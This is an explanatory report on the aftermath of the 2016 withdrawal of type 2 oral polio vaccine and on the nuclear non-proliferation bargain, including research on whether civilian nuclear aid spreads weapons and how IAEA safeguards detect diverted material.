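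Most countries inspected fewer than 30 percent of their health facilities for old vials. Nigeria inspected 12 percent and found more than 3.5 million vials. Leftover vaccine appears to have caused little harm overall, but it may have started an outbreak in Pakistan in 2019 that spread to Afghanistan. The two countries needed two years to stop type 2, which by then had paralysed more than 500 children.

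GPEI also had a rule for postponing the change. If a lasting outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2 appeared between March and September 2015, the countries would wait until at least April 2017. The rule did not cover outbreaks found after September, such as the Nigerian one. Genetic changes in virus samples later showed that type 2 had also been spreading unnoticed in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines well before April 2016.

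The rush to meet the conditions also caused problems. The Democratic Republic of the Congo went almost a year without a type 2 campaign, then held two national ones in March and April 2016. Vaccine virus from around that time started outbreaks that laboratories detected about a year later. The country has since had more than 700 cases.

### What followed

The first assessments were favourable. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, wrote *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, and in the first two years vaccine-derived type 2 appeared in only four countries. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) recalled in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* that forecasts had predicted outbreaks would fall towards zero within four years, assuming that countries would stop each one quickly. Instead, cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth.

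By 2024 the virus had reached 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them. GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion fighting the outbreaks. In the six years before the change, there were 318 cases in 15 countries. Da Silva Candido and colleagues, who counted only to September 2023, found 3,120 cases in 75 outbreaks. Half of these outbreaks had five cases or fewer, while six had more than 200 each.

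These counts leave out one benefit of withdrawing type 2, which is fewer cases of paralysis caused directly by the vaccine. The three-type vaccine paralysed 200 to 400 recipients and close contacts a year in this way. GPEI's policy statement *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of such cases to type 2, so withdrawing it may have spared as many as 150 people a year. By comparison, the outbreaks paralysed about 400 people a year.

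Molodecky and Sutter concluded that the change had failed. Their draft had called it "an unqualified failure", according to Leslie Roberts's article in Science, *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*.

They mainly blame the response to outbreaks. In the fourth year, 42 percent of detections came from places the vaccination campaigns had left out, and in 44 percent the next campaign began more than three months after GPEI's headquarters heard of the virus. The vaccine reserve was running low, and GPEI used about 110 million doses that year, hardly more than in the third, although cases had risen sixfold. Manufacturers could not refill the reserve quickly because strict rules on handling type 2 virus had led them to stop production. The same rules made it difficult to bring back the three-type vaccine.

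The evaluators also fault GPEI's leaders for being slow to see how serious the problem had become. The leaders' plan did not define failure or include a fallback, so nothing required them to change course.

Sutter was judging his own work, since he had been responsible for WHO's policy on the withdrawal until 2019. His verdict of failure is more credible because it counts against him, but there is reason to be cautious about his explanation, which puts more weight on how others carried out the change than on the decision to make it.

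However, another group of modellers, Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), also blames the response. In *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, they reran their model from 2017 conditions. Before the change, they had estimated a 94 percent chance of success if countries responded to each outbreak with four to six vaccination rounds reaching 80 percent of children. Countries typically began with two rounds, which in the worst places reached perhaps 15 percent of children. The new runs suggested that the recommended response could still have ended type 2 transmission. The modellers were testing their own advice with their own model, but the early outbreaks fit their conclusion. Pakistan and Syria followed the original response plan closely and stopped their first outbreaks, while Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not stop theirs.

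The two groups disagree about the injected vaccine. Molodecky and Sutter list its shortage among ten contributing causes. Thompson and colleagues never considered the vaccine a precondition, because it does little to stop transmission and can delay the discovery of an outbreak by preventing the paralysis that reveals it. Egypt's experience gives both sides some support. More than 95 percent of its children received their routine vaccines. When type 2 virus arrived in 2020, nobody developed paralysis, but the virus kept turning up in sewage for about two years.

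GPEI accepted that it had fallen short in preparing for the change and dealing with the outbreaks, but defended the decision as based on the best evidence at the time. It pointed out that type 2 cases had fallen by about 60 percent between 2020 and 2023, and said they were still falling in 2024. But the final count for 2024 was 449 cases, up from 395 in 2023, according to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*.

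### The redesigned vaccine

The vaccine that could stop a type 2 outbreak could also start another, so researchers redesigned the vaccine virus. They stabilised the part of its genome that keeps it weak and altered the enzyme that copies its genes, so that the enzyme makes fewer errors and the virus is less likely to swap genes with related viruses. WHO authorised the new vaccine, known as nOPV2, for emergency use in November 2020, and countries began using it in March 2021.

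Peak and colleagues estimated how much safer nOPV2 is than the older type 2 vaccines. After the 2016 change, 679 million doses of the older vaccines had started 80 outbreaks, or about 12 per 100 million doses. By August 2024, countries had used 1.19 billion doses of nOPV2, almost all in Africa. After adjusting for the size of each campaign, the children's immunity and the time it takes to detect an outbreak, the researchers calculated that the old vaccine would have caused 76 detected outbreaks in Africa by then. The new one had caused 18, or 76 percent fewer. The reduction was 92 percent in Nigeria but only 57 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where some campaigns left about 12 weeks between the first and second rounds, which gave the virus time to change. Most of the researchers work for the Gates Foundation, one of GPEI's partners.

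Promising the new vaccine (nOPV2) too early also did some harm at first. Health officials had heard that the old vaccine was risky and a better one was coming, so many countries delayed their campaigns to wait for it, then delayed them again because supplies were short. Outbreaks grew in the meantime. Thompson and colleagues found that even if nOPV2 had been ready before 2016, campaigns as weak as the real ones would probably not have ended type 2 transmission. The virus in the new vaccine may also spread less from vaccinated children to their contacts, in which case vaccinators have to reach more children directly.

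### Polio in late 2026

Only type 1 wild polio survives, and only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The two countries had 5 cases in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported 48 cases for the year by 24 October. Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice its total for 2025, and its health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had six by early October, compared with 31 in all of 2025, according to Herriman's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026).

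People move constantly between Afghanistan and Pakistan, so each country can reinfect the other. Each held about 30 vaccination campaigns between 2021 and 2024, but they fully synchronised only seven, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025). Afghan authorities and insurgents have repeatedly banned house-to-house vaccination. In Pakistan, the hunt for Osama bin Laden involved a sham hepatitis B vaccination campaign, and false rumours then spread that polio vaccinators were foreign agents. Attackers have since killed vaccinators and their police escorts.

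Vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus remains more widespread than wild poliovirus. It paralysed people in 20 countries in 2024, and late that year five European countries found a strain from Nigeria in their sewage.

GPEI's funding also fell in 2025. Wassilak and colleagues called this the initiative's most acute problem and warned that it could undo all the progress so far.

GPEI still plans to withdraw the remaining oral vaccine after it has eradicated wild polio. Molodecky and Sutter would add a second condition, that no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type has persisted. In 2024 they thought meeting both conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort, which puts withdrawal in 2029 at the earliest. A failure would do more harm than it did in 2016, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2.

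The evaluators recommend continuing vaccine production after the withdrawal so that countries could reverse it, and reviewing progress every three months against a definition of failure agreed beforehand. They also suggest that regions stop using the vaccine in turn, with Europe, the Americas and the western Pacific first and Africa among the last. GPEI could then learn from the places at least risk, although the countries that stopped early would be exposed to vaccine virus from those still using it. The evaluators want redesigned vaccines for types 1 and 3 to be ready for use before any of this begins. *Safety and immunogenicity of novel live attenuated type 1 and type 3 oral poliomyelitis vaccines* (2025) describes the first trial of these vaccines in people.

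## Civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb

Almost every government wanted to be rid of smallpox and polio. Nuclear diplomacy has had the harder task of persuading most governments to renounce a weapon that a few others keep. The main inducement has been civilian nuclear technology, which can also help a country build a bomb.

Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3 to 5 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share. The same plant can raise it further to 90 percent, which is suitable for a bomb. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel for new fuel or for weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the most sensitive steps in the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium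 to disposing of waste.

### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

In March 1946 an American government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which concluded that atomic weapons and civilian atomic energy needed the same industry. The committee doubted that inspectors could police rival national industries. It proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts, starting with the uranium mines, and leave safer work such as medical research to individual countries.

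Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to negotiate, took a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. It also objected to losing its veto and to letting foreigners run part of its economy. In December a United Nations commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952.

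By 1953 secrecy had failed to keep other countries from building the bomb. On 8 December that year, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would supply it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. Unlike Baruch, Eisenhower did not ask any country to hand over its nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union could take part without first agreeing on disarmament.

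The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes. It never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described. Supplier governments preferred to deal directly with their customers, because reactor sales brought them money and influence. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers acted for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with friendly countries, and very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided them.

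### The treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
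| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and do not help a non-nuclear state to get them |
| II | All other members | Do not acquire or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Non-nuclear members | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| III | All members that export | Supply non-nuclear states with nuclear material, and equipment for processing it, only under safeguards |
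| IV | All members | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and share equipment, material and knowledge as fully as possible |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm |

Treaties of mutual restraint, such as agreements to give up the bomb, are hard to enforce. Civilian nuclear technology helps because suppliers can withhold it, including fuel for power stations, from a country that breaks its promise. They lose only that customer and can keep supplying the rest. However, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may lawfully build most of what it needs for a bomb while under inspection. It may then leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing.

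Most countries joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

### Conditions on supply

India showed how weak the early conditions were. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements gave nobody the right to inspect the reactor. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

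The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought and urged sellers to be cautious with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group makes decisions by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export controls, although no treaty requires it to.

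A customer could still put an imported reactor under inspection and run a secret or uninspected plant elsewhere. The United States closed this gap in its own exports in 1978 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The rest of the group adopted the same rule only in 1992. The United States also pressed other suppliers case by case. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying they needed it for energy. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States at least partly succeeded each time in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

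In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, a large customer, from its rule that buyers must place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. It agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its military ones closed. Supporters argued that this put more Indian reactors under inspection. However, the exemption also gave India much of what other countries had received for forgoing nuclear weapons under the treaty.

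### What recipients get

For many countries the first benefit was a research reactor. These reactors are much smaller than power reactors and usually generate no electricity. Scientists use them to train staff, test materials and make radioactive isotopes, including the one used in most hospital scans that involve a radioactive tracer. Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica and Peru all ran research reactors without developing nuclear power during the period Miller studied.

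The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, experts and training, mainly for poorer countries. Much of its work has nothing to do with energy. It helps hospitals set up radiotherapy for cancer and helps farmers control insect pests by sterilising them with radiation. Sterilised males released into the wild mate without producing young, so the pest population falls. In the 1990s this method helped rid the main island of Zanzibar of the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle.

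The programme is small given its central role in a global bargain. It disbursed $114 million across 890 projects in 2010. Health and nuclear safety each took 18 percent of project spending, farming took 14 percent, and work on the fuel cycle took less than 6 percent. The money comes mainly from voluntary contributions to a fund, for which member states set a target of around €90 million a year in the early 2020s. That is less than €1 million for each of the well over a hundred countries that share it. By contrast, a single large power reactor costs several billion euros, and a country that wants one has to buy it from a supplier such as Russia, France or South Korea, usually with a loan.

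Countries qualify for technical cooperation through IAEA membership, so it isn't strictly a reward for joining the NPT. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, has taken part in at least 166 projects since 1973.

A country that buys reactors has to worry that its fuel supplier will cut it off for political reasons, which gives it an argument for building an enrichment plant. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to weaken that argument. It stores 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill the core of one large reactor, at a metals plant in Oskemen. With backing from the investor Warren Buffett, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the first $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the money, and the uranium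 arrived in 2019.

A country can buy from the bank at the market price if its ordinary supply has failed for non-commercial reasons and it is complying with its safeguards agreement. No country bought from the bank in its first years. The bank may still have reassured buyers, but its stock of one reactor load would not supply a country with a large nuclear industry through a long embargo. It also would not satisfy a government that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb.

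### Did sharing spread the weapons?

Civilian nuclear help could make a bomb easier to build by providing trained people and equipment, or by giving a government an innocent reason to buy what it needs. It could also make the government more dependent on suppliers who oppose a bomb. Political scientists have tried to measure which effect is stronger, mostly by recording each country's nuclear activities each year and estimating how they change the likelihood of a weapons programme, with other factors held constant.

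Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the same collection of more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported the statistical findings. Fuhrmann concluded that all forms of nuclear assistance can be misused, and that suppliers should reconsider how willing they are to provide it.

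The article led to a published exchange with four other scholars in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Matthew Kroenig had studied a much narrower category, "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb design, bomb material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. Less surprisingly, he also found that this assistance made weapons more likely.

In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow asked the same question about the IAEA. They counted the technical cooperation projects in each country and compared them with weapons programmes between 1972 and 2000. They focused on projects to find and process uranium, make fuel, or design and run reactors, rather than on medical and farming projects. The average country had 0.7 such projects under way. Increasing the number to 4.1, two standard deviations above the average, raised the predicted chance of having a weapons programme in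 a given year from 0.14 to 0.75 percent. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points.

The increase is more than fivefold, but from a very low base. A country already seeking a bomb also has good reason to ask for this kind of help, so Brown and Kaplow checked which came first. Countries with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to start a weapons programme even three years later, although that result was only marginally significant. The number of projects did not predict whether an existing programme would continue three years later. So assistance may encourage some countries to start a programme, while governments that already have one also seek assistance.

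Civilian nuclear assistance could also help a country build weapons. A former IAEA inspector said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources the agency had helped to develop. The agency also spent about $400,000 helping North Korea look for uranium between 1987 and 1994. The IAEA had stopped assisting with enrichment and reprocessing in 1977, but its checks on other projects were limited. Until 2005, its safeguards department reviewed them only after they had been approved. American officials identified 1,565 proposed projects as possible risks between 1998 and 2006, and the agency had given member states only the titles of 97 percent of them.

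Miller reached a different result by studying power stations. He counted 28 countries that built, began building or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that had pursued them since 1954, only five had started a nuclear energy programme first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running when its suspected weapons effort began, and historians disagree about whether it wanted a bomb at all.

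He then compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000:

| Energy programme | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Without such a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The worrying result in the second row may partly reflect the fact that countries with reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, and so better able to build a bomb anyway. Miller ran nine statistical models to separate the effect of energy programmes from those of wealth and industry. None showed a statistically significant effect of energy programmes, and seven pointed towards fewer weapons programmes. When he used the broader definition and allowed for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than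 seven.

These numbers rest on very few events. The 0.17 percent represents one weapons programme in 592 country-years with a running reactor, and the 0.51 percent comes from four programmes. Miller acknowledges that rare events make a real effect hard to detect, so his results are evidence against a large effect but don't prove that there is none. Energy programmes also made little clear difference to whether countries that sought a bomb succeeded. Four of the nine with an energy programme did, as did three of the eight without. If North Korea is moved from the second group to the first, because a foreign consortium briefly began building reactors there, the success rates become 50 and 29 percent.

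Miller's explanation is that nuclear energy attracts attention and creates dependence. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments when the country had an energy programme, and in 52 percent when it did not. They also overestimated far more often when there was an energy programme, so better information alone doesn't explain the difference. Countries seeking the bomb faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had an energy programme, compared with 9 percent if they did not.

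Taiwan was seeking a bomb when it began building power reactors in the 1970s, and it expected the reactors to supply half its electricity. In 1977 most of the officials discussing American demands said Taiwan had to accept them because the United States controlled its fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure, and both countries gave up their weapons programmes by the end of the decade. Sweden had planned from the 1940s to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear energy, but came to rely on American materials that it could not use for weapons without risking its energy plans. All three were friendly with the United States, however, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing its military protection. Pakistan and India were harder to persuade, partly because the United States waived its sanctions when it had other priorities.

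### What could reconcile the studies

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than 20 countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Those countries may have gained knowledge and contacts without coming to depend on foreign fuel. Miller counted reactors, which bring both knowledge and dependence on foreign fuel. Brown and Kaplow counted projects. Many of those projects taught skills close to those needed to build a bomb, and losing them would have done a country little harm.

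The results also depend on each study's dates and methods. Once Brown and Kaplow included IAEA projects in their model, agreements between countries no longer had a significant effect. But their data begin in 1972, so they omit the early years of Atoms for Peace, when controls were weakest. They also counted every year a weapons programme was active, whereas Miller looked at the year one began.

The evidence fits the view that small amounts of fuel-cycle help carry more risk than a power station that runs on imported fuel. It does not settle how much of that risk the help itself causes, because researchers cannot assign reactors at random and governments that want a bomb choose what to ask for. Fuhrmann wants suppliers to share less, while Miller wants the United States to export more to keep its leverage. The United States has instead lost ground as an exporter. By 2017 Russia dominated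 the export market, and American companies had won only four export sales among the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide. The restraint Miller describes will hold only if Russia, China and other sellers are as willing to cut off a customer as the United States was.

### Taking back the uranium

The most direct hazard that Atoms for Peace created, which none of these studies measures, was bomb-grade uranium at universities and research institutes. The United States and the Soviet Union had exported research reactors to dozens of countries, and many of the reactors came to run on highly enriched uranium because it allowed a small core to produce an intense beam of neutrons. Some of it was 90 percent uranium-235, so a thief who stole enough fresh fuel would not have needed an enrichment plant to make a bomb.

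In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which is impractical for a bomb. Engineers had to fit the same amount of uranium-235 into the same fuel plates. Going from 90 percent enrichment to just under 20 requires about four and a half times as much total uranium, so they had to develop much denser fuels. A few of the most powerful research reactors still need a denser fuel than any that is ready.

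Countries that converted also needed somewhere to send their old fuel. The United States took back fuel it had supplied, and from 2002 it worked with Russia and the IAEA to return Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia. One of the first shipments removed 48 kilograms of fresh 80 percent enriched uranium from the Vinča institute near Belgrade. The uranium contained about 38 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative contributed $5 million to help clean up the site, because the American government could not legally pay for all the work that Serbia wanted in return.

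By the end of 2018, the American government counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants that had converted or shut down, and more than six tonnes of weapons-usable material that it had helped remove or dispose of. Thirty-three countries and Taiwan had given up all their highly enriched uranium. Nigeria, the latest, returned its fuel to China, which had supplied the reactor. The campaign worked well partly because it offered a replacement, so a university could keep its reactor and its research, and the supplier usually paid much of the bill.

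### The complaint of unequal obligations

The NPT requires far more of some members than of others. Non-nuclear states accept inspection of all their civilian nuclear material, while the five nuclear-weapon states open only the facilities they choose. Article VI obliges the five to negotiate on disarmament but sets no deadline. They can point to a fall in the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. But all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, calls this lack of progress a "disarmament deficit" in *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

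Members review the treaty about every five years, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence in the draft that said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Many other countries wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

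The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision, so no country formally blocked it. In *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Chernenko (2026) reported that Andrei Belousov, head of the Russian delegation, pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to fail to agree on a final document. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even though they cannot ignore them. That would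 make it easier to agree on a document, but Iran's complaint is about the bargain itself. It had accepted inspections at the sites that two nuclear-armed states then attacked, and other governments may ask what protection inspections give them.

Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty's legal duties have not changed, and members at the conference still expressed general support for it. Six months later, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

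Some non-nuclear states have also pursued disarmament through the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans the weapons for all its members. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported in early December that the treaty's first review conference had agreed on a joint declaration, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

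## How inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use

A government's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb gives other countries little assurance unless they can tell whether it is being kept. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are meant to provide that evidence. Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material in civilian use, so that a government that took some for weapons would probably be caught while others still had time to respond. The inspectors have no power to stop it themselves. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that inspectors can sometimes prove a violation but can never definitively prove compliance.

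### From declaration to conclusion

A treaty member without nuclear weapons first declares all its nuclear material and where it is, then reports any changes. It also sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant, starting with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the design with the building during construction. These checks matter most at reprocessing plants, where more than 1,000 pipes and other lines may pass through the radiation shielding and inspectors cannot enter the most radioactive areas once the plant is running.

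Next comes the accounting. The operator periodically measures everything in the plant, usually once a year, and compares the result with the records:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Reactor fuel is easy to check because inspectors can count the assemblies one by one, but they have to weigh and sample liquids and powders. The measured amount rarely matches the records exactly, even at a plant that has diverted nothing, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to the equipment.

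Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera above a storage pond records any movement of used fuel. During a visit, inspectors check the seals and footage, compare the plant's records with the state's reports, and take their own measurements and samples. The IAEA's list of tricks to look for includes dummy fuel assemblies, falsified shipping records, and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors have left.

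Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. It draws its strongest conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, only for states that have accepted the wider inspections introduced after 1997. For most other non-nuclear states, it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use. Its conclusion for India, Israel and Pakistan covers only the items under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In 2025 the IAEA said it could no longer draw any conclusion for some states with little nuclear material, because their agreements still followed an old text that limits inspections.

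### How much, and how soon

The IAEA also needs a measure of how much missing material matters. It uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency bases its deadlines for detecting a loss, called timeliness goals, on how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had secretly prepared everything else. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) sets out these goals.

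| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
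| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### Why a large plant is hard to check

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. If 0.9 percent of the fuel is plutonium, a plant operating at that capacity handles 7,200 kg of plutonium a year. If the measurement uncertainty is 1 percent, the annual balance has a standard deviation of 72 kg.

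Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, they set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 118 kg. A real loss of 118 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

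(1.645 + 1.645) × 72 kg ≈ 240 kg

That is about 30 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely higher than if nothing were missing. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar figure, 246 kg, for Rokkasho.

Monthly balances make smaller losses detectable. The plant handles 600 kg in a month, so a 1 percent error is 6 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 20 kg. But an operator could stay below that amount by taking a little every month. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel out over the year, and inspectors could detect a total loss of around 70 kg. If an instrument always reads too high or too low, the errors add up and the detectable loss returns to 240 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that such biases persisted in measurements of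 plutonium solutions, at ten times the expected level. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would also produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

This calculation leaves out the plutonium still in the tanks, which someone has to measure or estimate for every monthly balance. Near-real-time accountancy repeats this daily or weekly to reveal suspicious trends. Studies from the 1980s suggested that it could detect losses of roughly 15 to 30 kg at large plants, still enough for two to four bombs. The IAEA began using the method in 1999 at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan (Richet, 2014, *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*).

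Surveillance also narrows the gap by making the plutonium harder to remove. Early in the process, the dissolved fuel contains only about 2 grams of plutonium per litre, so taking 8 kg would mean moving 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid through a pipe the inspectors had overlooked. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres would contain the same amount. Cameras and design checks clearly make theft harder, but nobody has found a good way to calculate by how much.

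Some plants have lost track of plutonium for long periods. By 1994 the Tokai fuel factory had about 69 kg unaccounted for, which the operator attributed to powder stuck in the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment to bring the figure below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in 2005. Lyman, a longtime critic of plutonium reprocessing, cites such cases as evidence that the IAEA cannot meet its goals at large plants. Neither case involved known diversion, but both took far longer to resolve than the one-month goal.

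IAEA officials have maintained that large reprocessing plants can be safeguarded. Very few such plants exist outside the nuclear-weapon states. The congressional analysts thought, with good reason after Iraq, that finding secret plants was probably more important than measuring more precisely at known ones.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers to search the country, and they uncovered a huge secret weapons programme, part of it close to buildings the IAEA had been inspecting. Iraq was separating uranium with powerful electromagnets and could have had enough for weapons within a few years. It had also put undeclared uranium through a reactor under safeguards and extracted 3 grams of plutonium, far too little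 for a bomb but still a violation.

The safeguards had failed to detect the programme mainly because governments had asked the IAEA only to check declared material, and had not given it the political backing or money to search for anything else. The agency concentrated its inspections where there was the most material, so even in the mid-1990s it was spending 46 percent of its safeguards budget on Germany, Japan and Canada.

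In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its member states approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, its factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at a nuclear site.

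Inspectors can also take environmental samples more widely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can reveal how highly a plant has enriched its uranium, and they are very difficult to remove completely from a building.

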